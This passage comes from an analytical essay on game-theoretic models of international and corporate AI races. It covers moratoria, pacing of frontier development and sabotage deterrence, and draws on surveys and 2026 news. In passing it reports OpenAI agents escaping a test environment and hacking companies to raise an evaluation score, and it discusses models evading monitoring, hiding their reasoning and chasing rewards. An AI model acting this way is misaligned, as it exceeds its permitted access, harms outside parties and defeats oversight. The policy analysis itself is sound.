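When C is 4, the critical belief rises from 31% in the original model to 63%. Even when C is 9, where the original model has no stable race, a state would need to be 30% confident in its rival.

Under a true halt, a lead no longer affects which outcomes are stable, but it does affect how much trust each side needs. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 4, the leader's critical belief is 75% and the laggard's is 29%, because the leader has more to lose by standing still while its rival builds. In the original model, by contrast, the laggard was the obstacle to a pause. If a state could notice cheating and restart its own programme in time, the results would fall somewhere between those of the two versions.

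### The 15% risk

Roussel and colleagues support their figure of 15% with a survey in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. In the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the mean was between 14% and 19%. So 15% is close to the mean but well above the median.

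Other estimates fall on both sides of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists higher figures from individuals, including 10% to 20% for extinction from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 25% for things going "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These are all estimates of the total risk from AI, but the model requires the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which nobody in these surveys was asked to estimate.

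The choice of number matters because s sets both the risk of racing and the speed that racing gains. Lowering the risk from 15% to 5% therefore makes racing both safer and less useful, and for level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 the Trust range shrinks to between 2.9 and 5.2. Raising the risk to 30% widens the range to between 0.6 and 21. On these figures, a more dangerous form of racing makes a joint pause easier to sustain and a joint race harder to escape.

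The speed gain does not have to change with the risk. If the gain from racing is always 0.15, the Trust range is 6.8 to 32 at a 5% risk and 0.3 to 3.1 at a 30% risk. Surveys cannot show which version is right, because that depends on how much time safety work takes.

### Is the perceived cost rising?

States act on the cost they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the statement on extinction risk that leading researchers and chief executives signed two months later, polls from the same year, and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. These show that concern had become respectable, but they are weaker evidence of a rising trend because most of the polls and statements date from a single year.

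Repeated surveys show mixed trends. AI researchers' average estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although their answers to the questions about extinction hardly changed. Among the American public, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The 2023 poll that Roussel and colleagues cite found 43%, but the two pollsters asked different questions.

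Public concern also has to influence the people who decide. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad one, but it also notes that President Trump backs fast development. Support for slowing down is not the same as support for a pause. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

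Another problem is that most of these poll questions measure how likely or how worrying people think a catastrophe is, whereas C is how bad it would be if it happened. People have presumably always thought extinction would be very bad. If they now think it is more likely, that is a change in s, which the previous calculations show can move the limits in either direction.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI that is based on the paper, is more cautious about the current situation. It concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing, and that problems of trust and verification could block a moratorium even if that expectation changed.

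### When states can cut safety a little

The moratorium model builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where each team picks any safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety is certain to win. A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example that at an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

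The older model has no equivalent of the Trust world. Roussel and colleagues attribute their two new worlds, Trust and Subversion, to two changes: a choice between two fixed options, and a cost of catastrophe that can exceed the value of winning. The second change only alters the units. Adding C to each of their payoffs and dividing by 1 + C makes a safe win worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a safe loss 1 − W/(1 + C). Enmity in the older model is therefore W/(1 + C), so that model already covers states with C above 1. When W is 1, these are the states with enmity below one half. The rescaling also shows that W and C affect the stable outcomes only through this ratio.

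That leaves the choice between two fixed options as the source of the new worlds, and a model with luck but continuous safety confirms this. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the same formula for the chance of winning as Roussel and colleagues, with a "decisiveness" m in place of 1/σ. It proves that when both states know each other's capability, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither state randomises. For states with equal capability, solving the paper's payoffs gives a safety level of 2σ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, safety rises steadily with C and reaches 1 at C = 4.

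When C is 3 and the only alternative to pausing is a 15% risk, two pausing states will both keep to the pause. If they can choose any level of risk, one of them gains by taking a risk of about 2%, which puts it slightly ahead. The other then has a reason to respond, and the process stops only when both are taking a 20% risk, which is worse than racing in the two-option model. When C is 6, two racing states that can choose any level of risk would each gain by becoming a little safer, and they end up at full safety, whereas in the two-option model they could remain stuck in a race.

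Roussel and colleagues defend the two options by arguing that governments do decide between pausing and racing. This is plausible for the public decision to sign or leave an agreement, but less so for behavior within one, where a laboratory might run one evaluation fewer or train a model slightly larger than the rules allow. Between costs of 1.59 and 4, a joint pause is stable only if there is a clear line that states cannot cross by small steps. A moratorium with a sharp, checkable definition would come closer to the two-option game than a general promise to be careful. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues development but puts more effort into safety.

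The models also assume that the race ends when one side wins. In a comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author points out that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, joint pausing might be the only equilibrium over a range of probabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In the first, a second racer adds a new danger, as it could in the RAND model. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead divide a fixed amount of responsibility between winner and loser, so each state's own precautions matter less and it takes fewer.

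### Knowing a rival's capability

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues compare that case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which teams don't know even their own. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

They found that the risk of disaster was lowest when teams knew nothing about capabilities, including their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give no risk in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows nothing can't tell when cutting corners would help it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When capabilities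 are public and the gap Δ is smaller than the enmity e, the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e, which is just low enough that the other team gains nothing by undercutting it. There is then a risk of disaster whenever the two teams are close, however capable they are.

Even in this model, the risk is not always highest when capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, it is 67% when they are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

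Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge. Unlike them, they find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case, in which the better performer always wins. When luck also affects the result, a close rival can't be sure of winning by cutting corners on safety, so states that know the race is close become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

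In one example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the order reverses at a decisiveness of 6, or a σ of about 0.17. Roussel and colleagues use σ values of 0.1 and 0.2, one below this threshold and one above it. However, the example describes bitter rivals. With W at 1, an enmity of 0.9 corresponds to a C of only 0.11, far below the level at which a pause between evenly matched states becomes stable. In the limit where luck disappears, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% for both public and private knowledge, so secrecy has almost no benefit.

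Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind, and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, showed everyone that the two space programmes were close, and the American one sped up. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model. The missile race was mainly a build-up of numbers, and the American reaction owed as much to a false estimate of Soviet strength as to a lack of information.

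Roussel and colleagues conjecture that, in their own model, more uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain. A simple case supports this. Suppose two states know that one of them leads by 0.2 but neither knows which, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Joint pausing is then stable once C reaches 0.72, and joint racing stops being stable at about 2.03. When both know who is ahead, joint pausing is stable only once C reaches 3.56. Uncertainty lowers this threshold because each state might already be the leader, in which case racing would add risk for very little gain. But this requires that neither state knows whether it is ahead. Once one learns that it is the laggard, it will race against a pausing leader at any C below 3.56.

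## The pacing model: a target that moves with safety research

In the moratorium model, each state sets its safety level once, and a joint pause may break down if either state can take slightly more risk than the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two developers change speed at any moment while watching each other's progress, so a developer that briefly speeds up gains little before its rival responds. Restraint in this model means pacing, or advancing no faster than safety work can keep up with. The players are firms that care only about profit. A footnote suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the paper does not model states.

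### Speed, safety and disaster

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant rate g, which is above 0 but below full speed and which the firms cannot change.

There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) depends on how far above it the firm is. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms.

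Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit and the rival's progress lowers it by less, so both earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profit at a rate r. Development costs nothing, so the danger of a disaster is the only reason to slow down.

### The racing rule and the pacing rule

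Under the racing rule, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing rule, its behavior depends on who is ahead. When firms are level, they race while they are below the threshold, since that is safe, and then advance in step with it. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because during a long pause they would lose too much growth and remain exposed to disaster.

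When one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the leader's capability. The leader can slow down at once, race for a while and then wait for the follower, or race forever. Slowing down leads to joint pacing, but the leader gives up its whole lead, so a leader with a large lead will prefer to keep racing.

### Three ranges of risk

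The hazard grows during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. Their main theorem compares this number with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), joint racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, the racing rule and the pacing rule are both equilibria.
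- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing rule is an equilibrium and the racing rule is not.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that two firms that are level give up by pacing together instead of racing together. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races, and it is higher because the leader loses its own growth and is still hurt by the rival's. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so two stable outcomes exist only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

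In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard starts at zero and rises with distance from the threshold. Its effective value is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs, so both rules are equilibria. The table also includes other effective hazards. It gives payoffs for two firms that both start at the threshold, as multiples of their initial rate of profit.

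| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Stable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.40 | both |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | both |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | pacing only |

In the middle range, this is a coordination game, and joint pacing is a coordination target. When only racing is stable, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. They race because the danger would reduce their profits too little to be worth avoiding.

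In the RAND model, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of danger because a single racer causes the full risk. In the pacing model, a leader that slows down makes the world safer until its rival catches up. Above the upper cutoff, that safer period is worth more to the leader than its lead, even if the rival never slows down.

In the same example from Fudenberg and Koh, the larger a leader's lead in the middle range, the more it must trust its rival before slowing down. A leader at the threshold with a lead of 0.1 gets a payoff of 0.345 if it races. If it slows down until the rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, and the payoffs imply that it gets 0.370 if the rival paces. Slowing down is therefore better than racing if the leader believes the probability that the rival will pace is above about 17%. This critical belief rises to 48% for a lead of 0.2,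 and with a lead of 0.3 the leader would not slow down immediately even if it were certain that the rival would pace. As in the moratorium model, the size of a lead can determine whether a joint outcome is available.

The cutoffs are hard to meet for firms that count only profit. Suppose racing together would double both firms' profits every year and pacing together would double them every two years. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, pacing is an equilibrium only when racing carries at least a 29% chance of disaster per year. That is a far higher chance than the surveyed experts expect from AI over many decades. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about losses to society would pace at lower risks. A government would presumably count those losses, which is a reason to expect states could sustain pacing where profit-seeking firms could not.

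### Faster safety research

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because a firm that keeps in step with the threshold gives up less growth. When the hazard is constant above the threshold, fast enough research also eliminates the racing equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.9 with the same profit parameters, only racing is stable if g is 0.05, both racing and pacing are stable if g is 0.5, and only pacing is stable if g is 0.6.

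The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and increases in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Faster research then makes racing safer too, because racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly. As g approaches full speed, the cost of slowing down and the danger of not slowing down both shrink towards zero, and either can be larger. With the same profit parameters, racing is stable if each unit of distance adds at most about 7.5 to the hazard when g is 0.5, or about 4.75 when g is 0.9. This limit never falls below 4, however fast the research. If a small overshoot is only slightly dangerous, more money for safety research will not necessarily end a race.

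Patience helps too when the hazard rises during a race, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages.

### When firms can respond to the past

The racing and pacing rules depend only on the firms' present positions. Firms could also respond to earlier behavior, for instance by punishing a past breach. Fudenberg and Koh therefore examine all subgame-perfect equilibria, which allow such responses but require that a firm would want to carry out any threat it makes.

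These threats do not lower the cutoff for pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent joint pacing is possible exactly when level firms would always do at least as well by pacing as by racing together, and a grim trigger can then sustain it. A grim trigger lowered the danger needed for restraint in the RAND model, but it does not do so here because firms following the ordinary pacing rule already respond to a race at once.

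Below the lower cutoff, perpetual racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome for level firms at the threshold if they also discount the future heavily enough that r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, this ratio is 5 and r is only 3, so the theorem does not rule out some limited cooperation below the cutoff.

When risk is high, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium outcome. Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds when r is above α and g is above one half. A firm can always pause and rely on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster that would ruin them both. This guarantees the firm a minimum payoff, so no equilibrium can be dangerous enough to give it less.

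If the hazard is constant, lies between the two cutoffs and satisfies r + hazard < α, the firms have an equilibrium in which they take turns developing above the threshold. Both firms earn more in this equilibrium than they do by pacing, so if they coordinate on the most profitable equilibrium, they might choose one that is riskier than pacing.

### Progress that the rival cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them. An extension of the pacing model adds a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that breaks a joint pace can then race unseen during the lag, and it keeps the resulting lead after its rival finds out.

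Pacing cannot be an equilibrium when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but it can be one at any lag when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is between the two and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only up to some maximum lag. With the earlier profit parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9, that maximum is 0.61 units of time, or ten and a half months if joint racing would double profits every year. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only about six weeks.

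Firms stop trusting each other enough to pace well before the maximum. When two level firms each choose between racing from the start and pacing until they see the other race, the payoffs imply the critical beliefs below. These assume a hazard of 0.9, which in this example means a 46% chance of disaster per year of racing.

| Lag | Critical belief |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 59% |
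| 6 months | 82% |
| 10.5 months | 100% |

If there is no lag in detecting a rival's racing, a firm level with its rival risks nothing by trying to pace, because it can start racing the moment its rival does. If racing can be concealed for three months, joint racing is already risk-dominant, and beyond ten and a half months the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Secrecy can therefore change the game even when the danger and the firms' preferences stay the same.

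Evidence from AI companies suggests that the lag matters in practice. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

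### What a state could observe

To follow the pacing rule, a state would need to know how capable the leading systems are and how much capability current safety methods can handle. Both are public knowledge in the basic model. The state would also have to believe that its rival was willing to slow down, which the model assumes. In 2026 several proposals from AI companies and their employees addressed how to observe capabilities and safety progress, though mostly between American companies.

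On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance ..." automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary but, as Nolan (2026) makes clear in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,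 did not call for an immediate slowdown. Preparing early makes sense in the model because firms already far above the threshold will race even under the pacing rule.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on risks can keep up. He does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures. His plan has three steps:

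1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators may publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company can remove sensitive information but not merely unfavorable findings. Infobae objects that this lets others watch Anthropic without obliging it to slow down, and that every step that would slow it depends on someone else.

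The objection is correct, but observation is more valuable in the model than Infobae acknowledges. Fudenberg and Koh name embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the lag, and a shorter lag makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk. How much evaluators help depends on what they can tell rivals. In METR's investigation, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

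Altman agreed that pacing did not mean stopping. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he thinks companies could begin without new laws or an antitrust exemption and would need government mainly for international coordination. Amodei, by contrast, thinks some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. In November he turned his plan into principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their successors without human oversight), and pacing of the frontier. Under the plan, as described in Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed third parties could block training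 or deployment, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one.

Such a waiting period would also help against secrecy, because a rival would have two or three months to discover a hidden advance before the developer could use it to get further ahead.

### A shared measure of capability

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. The limits would rise as safeguards and human capabilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.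 Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that common standards are meant to let developers be cautious without falling behind their rivals.

Altman and Brockman want to measure capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he cannot say which. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a specified milestone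 in monitoring AI behavior.

Pachocki's limit is close to the pacing rule, with perplexity as the measure of capability and monitoring milestones as the safety threshold. However, the threshold in the model rises steadily, while Pachocki's limit would stay fixed until researchers reached the next milestone. If their work stalled, pacing would become a pause, which is harder to sustain because a lower g raises both cutoffs.

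Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that its measure, perplexity, misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity reflects pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model further by rewarding success at tasks, can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining score. Kaplan compared the pretraining scores of several OpenAI models with an index of their overall capability.

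| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could easily game the measure once it became a target, and that such a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores instead of doing what their developers want.

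The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan on the main point. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from other methods. In the pacing model, this is equivalent to a very long lag, because a developer could have raced throughout that period while appearing to stand still.

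Pachocki had acknowledged this gap, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data, so the dispute is mainly about how much weight perplexity should carry. Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power because it also reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used much less. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and embedded auditors.

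A rival state could not take a reported perplexity score on trust. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and Diario TI notes that the proposal does not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke a limit. Companies could all admit the same evaluator. Two governments would have to admit foreign inspectors, or a third party both trusted, to their most sensitive projects. States might instead try to enforce a pace by threatening sabotage, but they would still have to detect a breach.

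The safety threshold may be even harder to measure than capability. Pachocki expects some of the main methods of auditing models to work less well as perplexity falls, and Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it out where people can read it. Capability growth can therefore lower the threshold, whereas in the model the threshold only rises. Kaplan thinks stronger monitoring models can still help catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

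### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that pacing would serve the companies proposing it. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Amodei had faced this charge before his September essay. When he called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

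A company's willingness to pace does not show whether the critics are right, since in the middle range two selfish firms both profit from pacing. The model also has only two firms, so it cannot show what would happen to new competitors or to customers. In the model, danger comes only from the most capable developer, so there is no safety reason to slow down a firm that is still below the threshold, and the pacing rule lets such a firm race. This suggests that rules imposing heavy costs on small developers far behind the frontier would fit the critics' description much better than limits that applied only at the frontier.

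Applied to states, the same reasoning is awkward for a leader that wants to keep its lead. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers more time without sacrificing the United States' lead, and he wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets the follower catch up before the two advance together. The follower in the model has no reason to slow down earlier, because its progress brings it profit and adds no risk. An agreement that preserved the American lead would have to offer China something else.

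## The sabotage models: restraint held in place by threats

In the pacing model, a developer that sees its rival speed up can respond only by speeding up too. A state can also disable the rival's project. Two accounts of this option reach opposite conclusions. In Root's RAND paper, mutual sabotage is the bad outcome that the two states end up in. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that each side's ability to sabotage the other deters both from any bid for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

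### Sabotage as a dominant choice

Root models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which sabotage replaces racing. Economic growth is highest if both states cooperate, but sabotage is the dominant choice for each, so both sabotage.

For this to happen, a state must gain something by damaging a rival that is cooperating. It might take over some of the rival's markets or simply want to be ahead. Suppose an attack takes 1 point from the attacker and 3 from the victim. A state that cares only about its own losses would not attack. A state that values each point its rival loses at half a point gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 by attacking, whatever the rival does. If both states think this way, both attack. Each then loses 4 points and counts its rival's loss of 4 as a gain of 2, so it ends up 2 points worse off than if neither had attacked.

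Root's later games add "wonder weapons" that could come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition less stable. A decisive weapon makes it more urgent to stop the rival from getting one, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike puts the state that waits at a disadvantage.

The effect of repetition is more surprising, because repeated play made restraint easier in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. That result assumes that a state can still hit back after its rival breaks the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, a first attack might leave the victim unable to respond, so that the attacker gets 5 in every later round. If the chance of this is zero, restraint can hold when the probability of another round is at least one third. If the chance is 50%, that probability has to be at least two thirds, and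 if the chance is above two thirds, no amount of repetition is enough.

Repetition can strengthen the incentive to attack. Suppose a first attack disarms the victim 80% of the time. A state gains 1 point by attacking if the game is played once. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, it gains 4.6 points in total, because the attacker benefits from its advantage for longer.

### Sabotage as an answer to racing

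Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat sabotage as a state's response to a threat. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks their argument into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, it will therefore interfere with the American project, and the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney uses these two countries for simplicity, but the same logic applies if their roles are swapped or if Russia replaces China.

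The argument can be written as a game with three moves. The leader chooses between restraint and a bid for dominance. If the rival sees a bid, it decides whether to sabotage it. The leader then backs down or escalates. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| What happens | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The leader holds back | 4 | 4 |
| The leader makes a bid and the rival does nothing | 10 | 0 |
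| The rival sabotages the bid and the leader backs down | 2 | 3 |
| The rival sabotages the bid and the leader escalates | −20 | −20 |

After sabotage, the leader backs down because that gives it 2 instead of −20. The rival can foresee this, so it sabotages any bid, which gives it 3 instead of 0. The leader foresees the sabotage and holds back, which gives it 4 instead of 2. If both states know all the payoffs and can see each other's moves, the threat of sabotage keeps the leader from racing, and the rival never has to carry it out.

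The game has a second equilibrium, in which the leader makes its bid and the rival does nothing because it expects the leader to escalate. The threat is empty, since escalating would leave the leader 22 points worse off than backing down. The leader could make it credible by binding itself in advance to retaliate, and Delaney lists such a commitment among the policies that someone who preferred American racing to MAIM would want. The game's last two moves have the structure of chicken. Each side gains by convincing the other that it will not give way, but if both commit themselves, they end up in the war that neither wants.

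### How sure each side must be

Governments don't know each other's payoffs and may not see each other's moves. In the example, the rival should sabotage only if it thinks the leader is at least 87% likely to back down. If the rival values living under the leader's dominance at −10 instead of 0, that threshold falls to 43%.

A leader that intends to back down if the rival stops it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is at least

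(W − R)/(W − F)

where W is the value of an unopposed bid, R the value of restraint and F the value of a failed bid. Here that is 6/8, or 75%. To stop the leader, the rival has to notice the bid, decide to act and succeed. If each of these is 90% likely, the overall chance is only 73%, and the leader should race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise makes stability depend on both sides having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

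When the technology is dangerous, a lower chance of being stopped is enough to deter the leader. If an unopposed bid carries a 10% chance of a loss of control worth −20 to each state, its value to the leader falls from 10 to 7, and the chance of being stopped needed to deter it falls to 60%. The rival also has more reason to stop the bid, because it would suffer from the loss of control too.

### Why the two accounts disagree

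The accounts differ mainly in what a state gets for holding back. In Root's first game, a state does better by sabotaging even a cooperative rival, so cooperating does not protect a state from sabotage. The deterrence account assumes that rivals will leave a state alone if it does not bid for dominance.

Suppose, in the example, that the rival might sabotage even a leader that holds back, which would reduce the leader's payoff from 4 to 2. If the rival can stop 80% of bids, a bid is worth 3.6 on average, so the leader should hold back only if it sees less than a 20% chance of being sabotaged anyway. If the rival can stop 90% of bids, the leader can tolerate a chance of up to 60%. Deterrence therefore needs a believable promise not to sabotage a restrained leader as well as a believable threat to sabotage a bid, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has little reason to hold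 back.

Threats also depend on the timing of moves. In Root's first game, each state chooses only once, so no state can carry out a threat afterward. Later moves help only if the victim of an attack or the target of a bid can still use them.

Decisive weapons make the prize larger and defeat worse, and each account emphasizes one of these effects. If a successful bid is worth 20 to the leader and −10 to the rival, the rival will sabotage even when it thinks the leader is only 43% likely to back down, which makes its threat more believable. But the leader is also harder to deter, and holds back only if it sees at least an 89% chance of being stopped. Whether such weapons stabilize the race depends on how well the rival's ability to detect and stop a project keeps up with its fear of it.

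Catastrophic risk also plays a different role in each account. Root adds it in the last game, where it gives both states something to cooperate on. In the deterrence account, it gives China another reason to sabotage, since an AI that escaped American control would endanger China too.

### Can a state see the bid in time?

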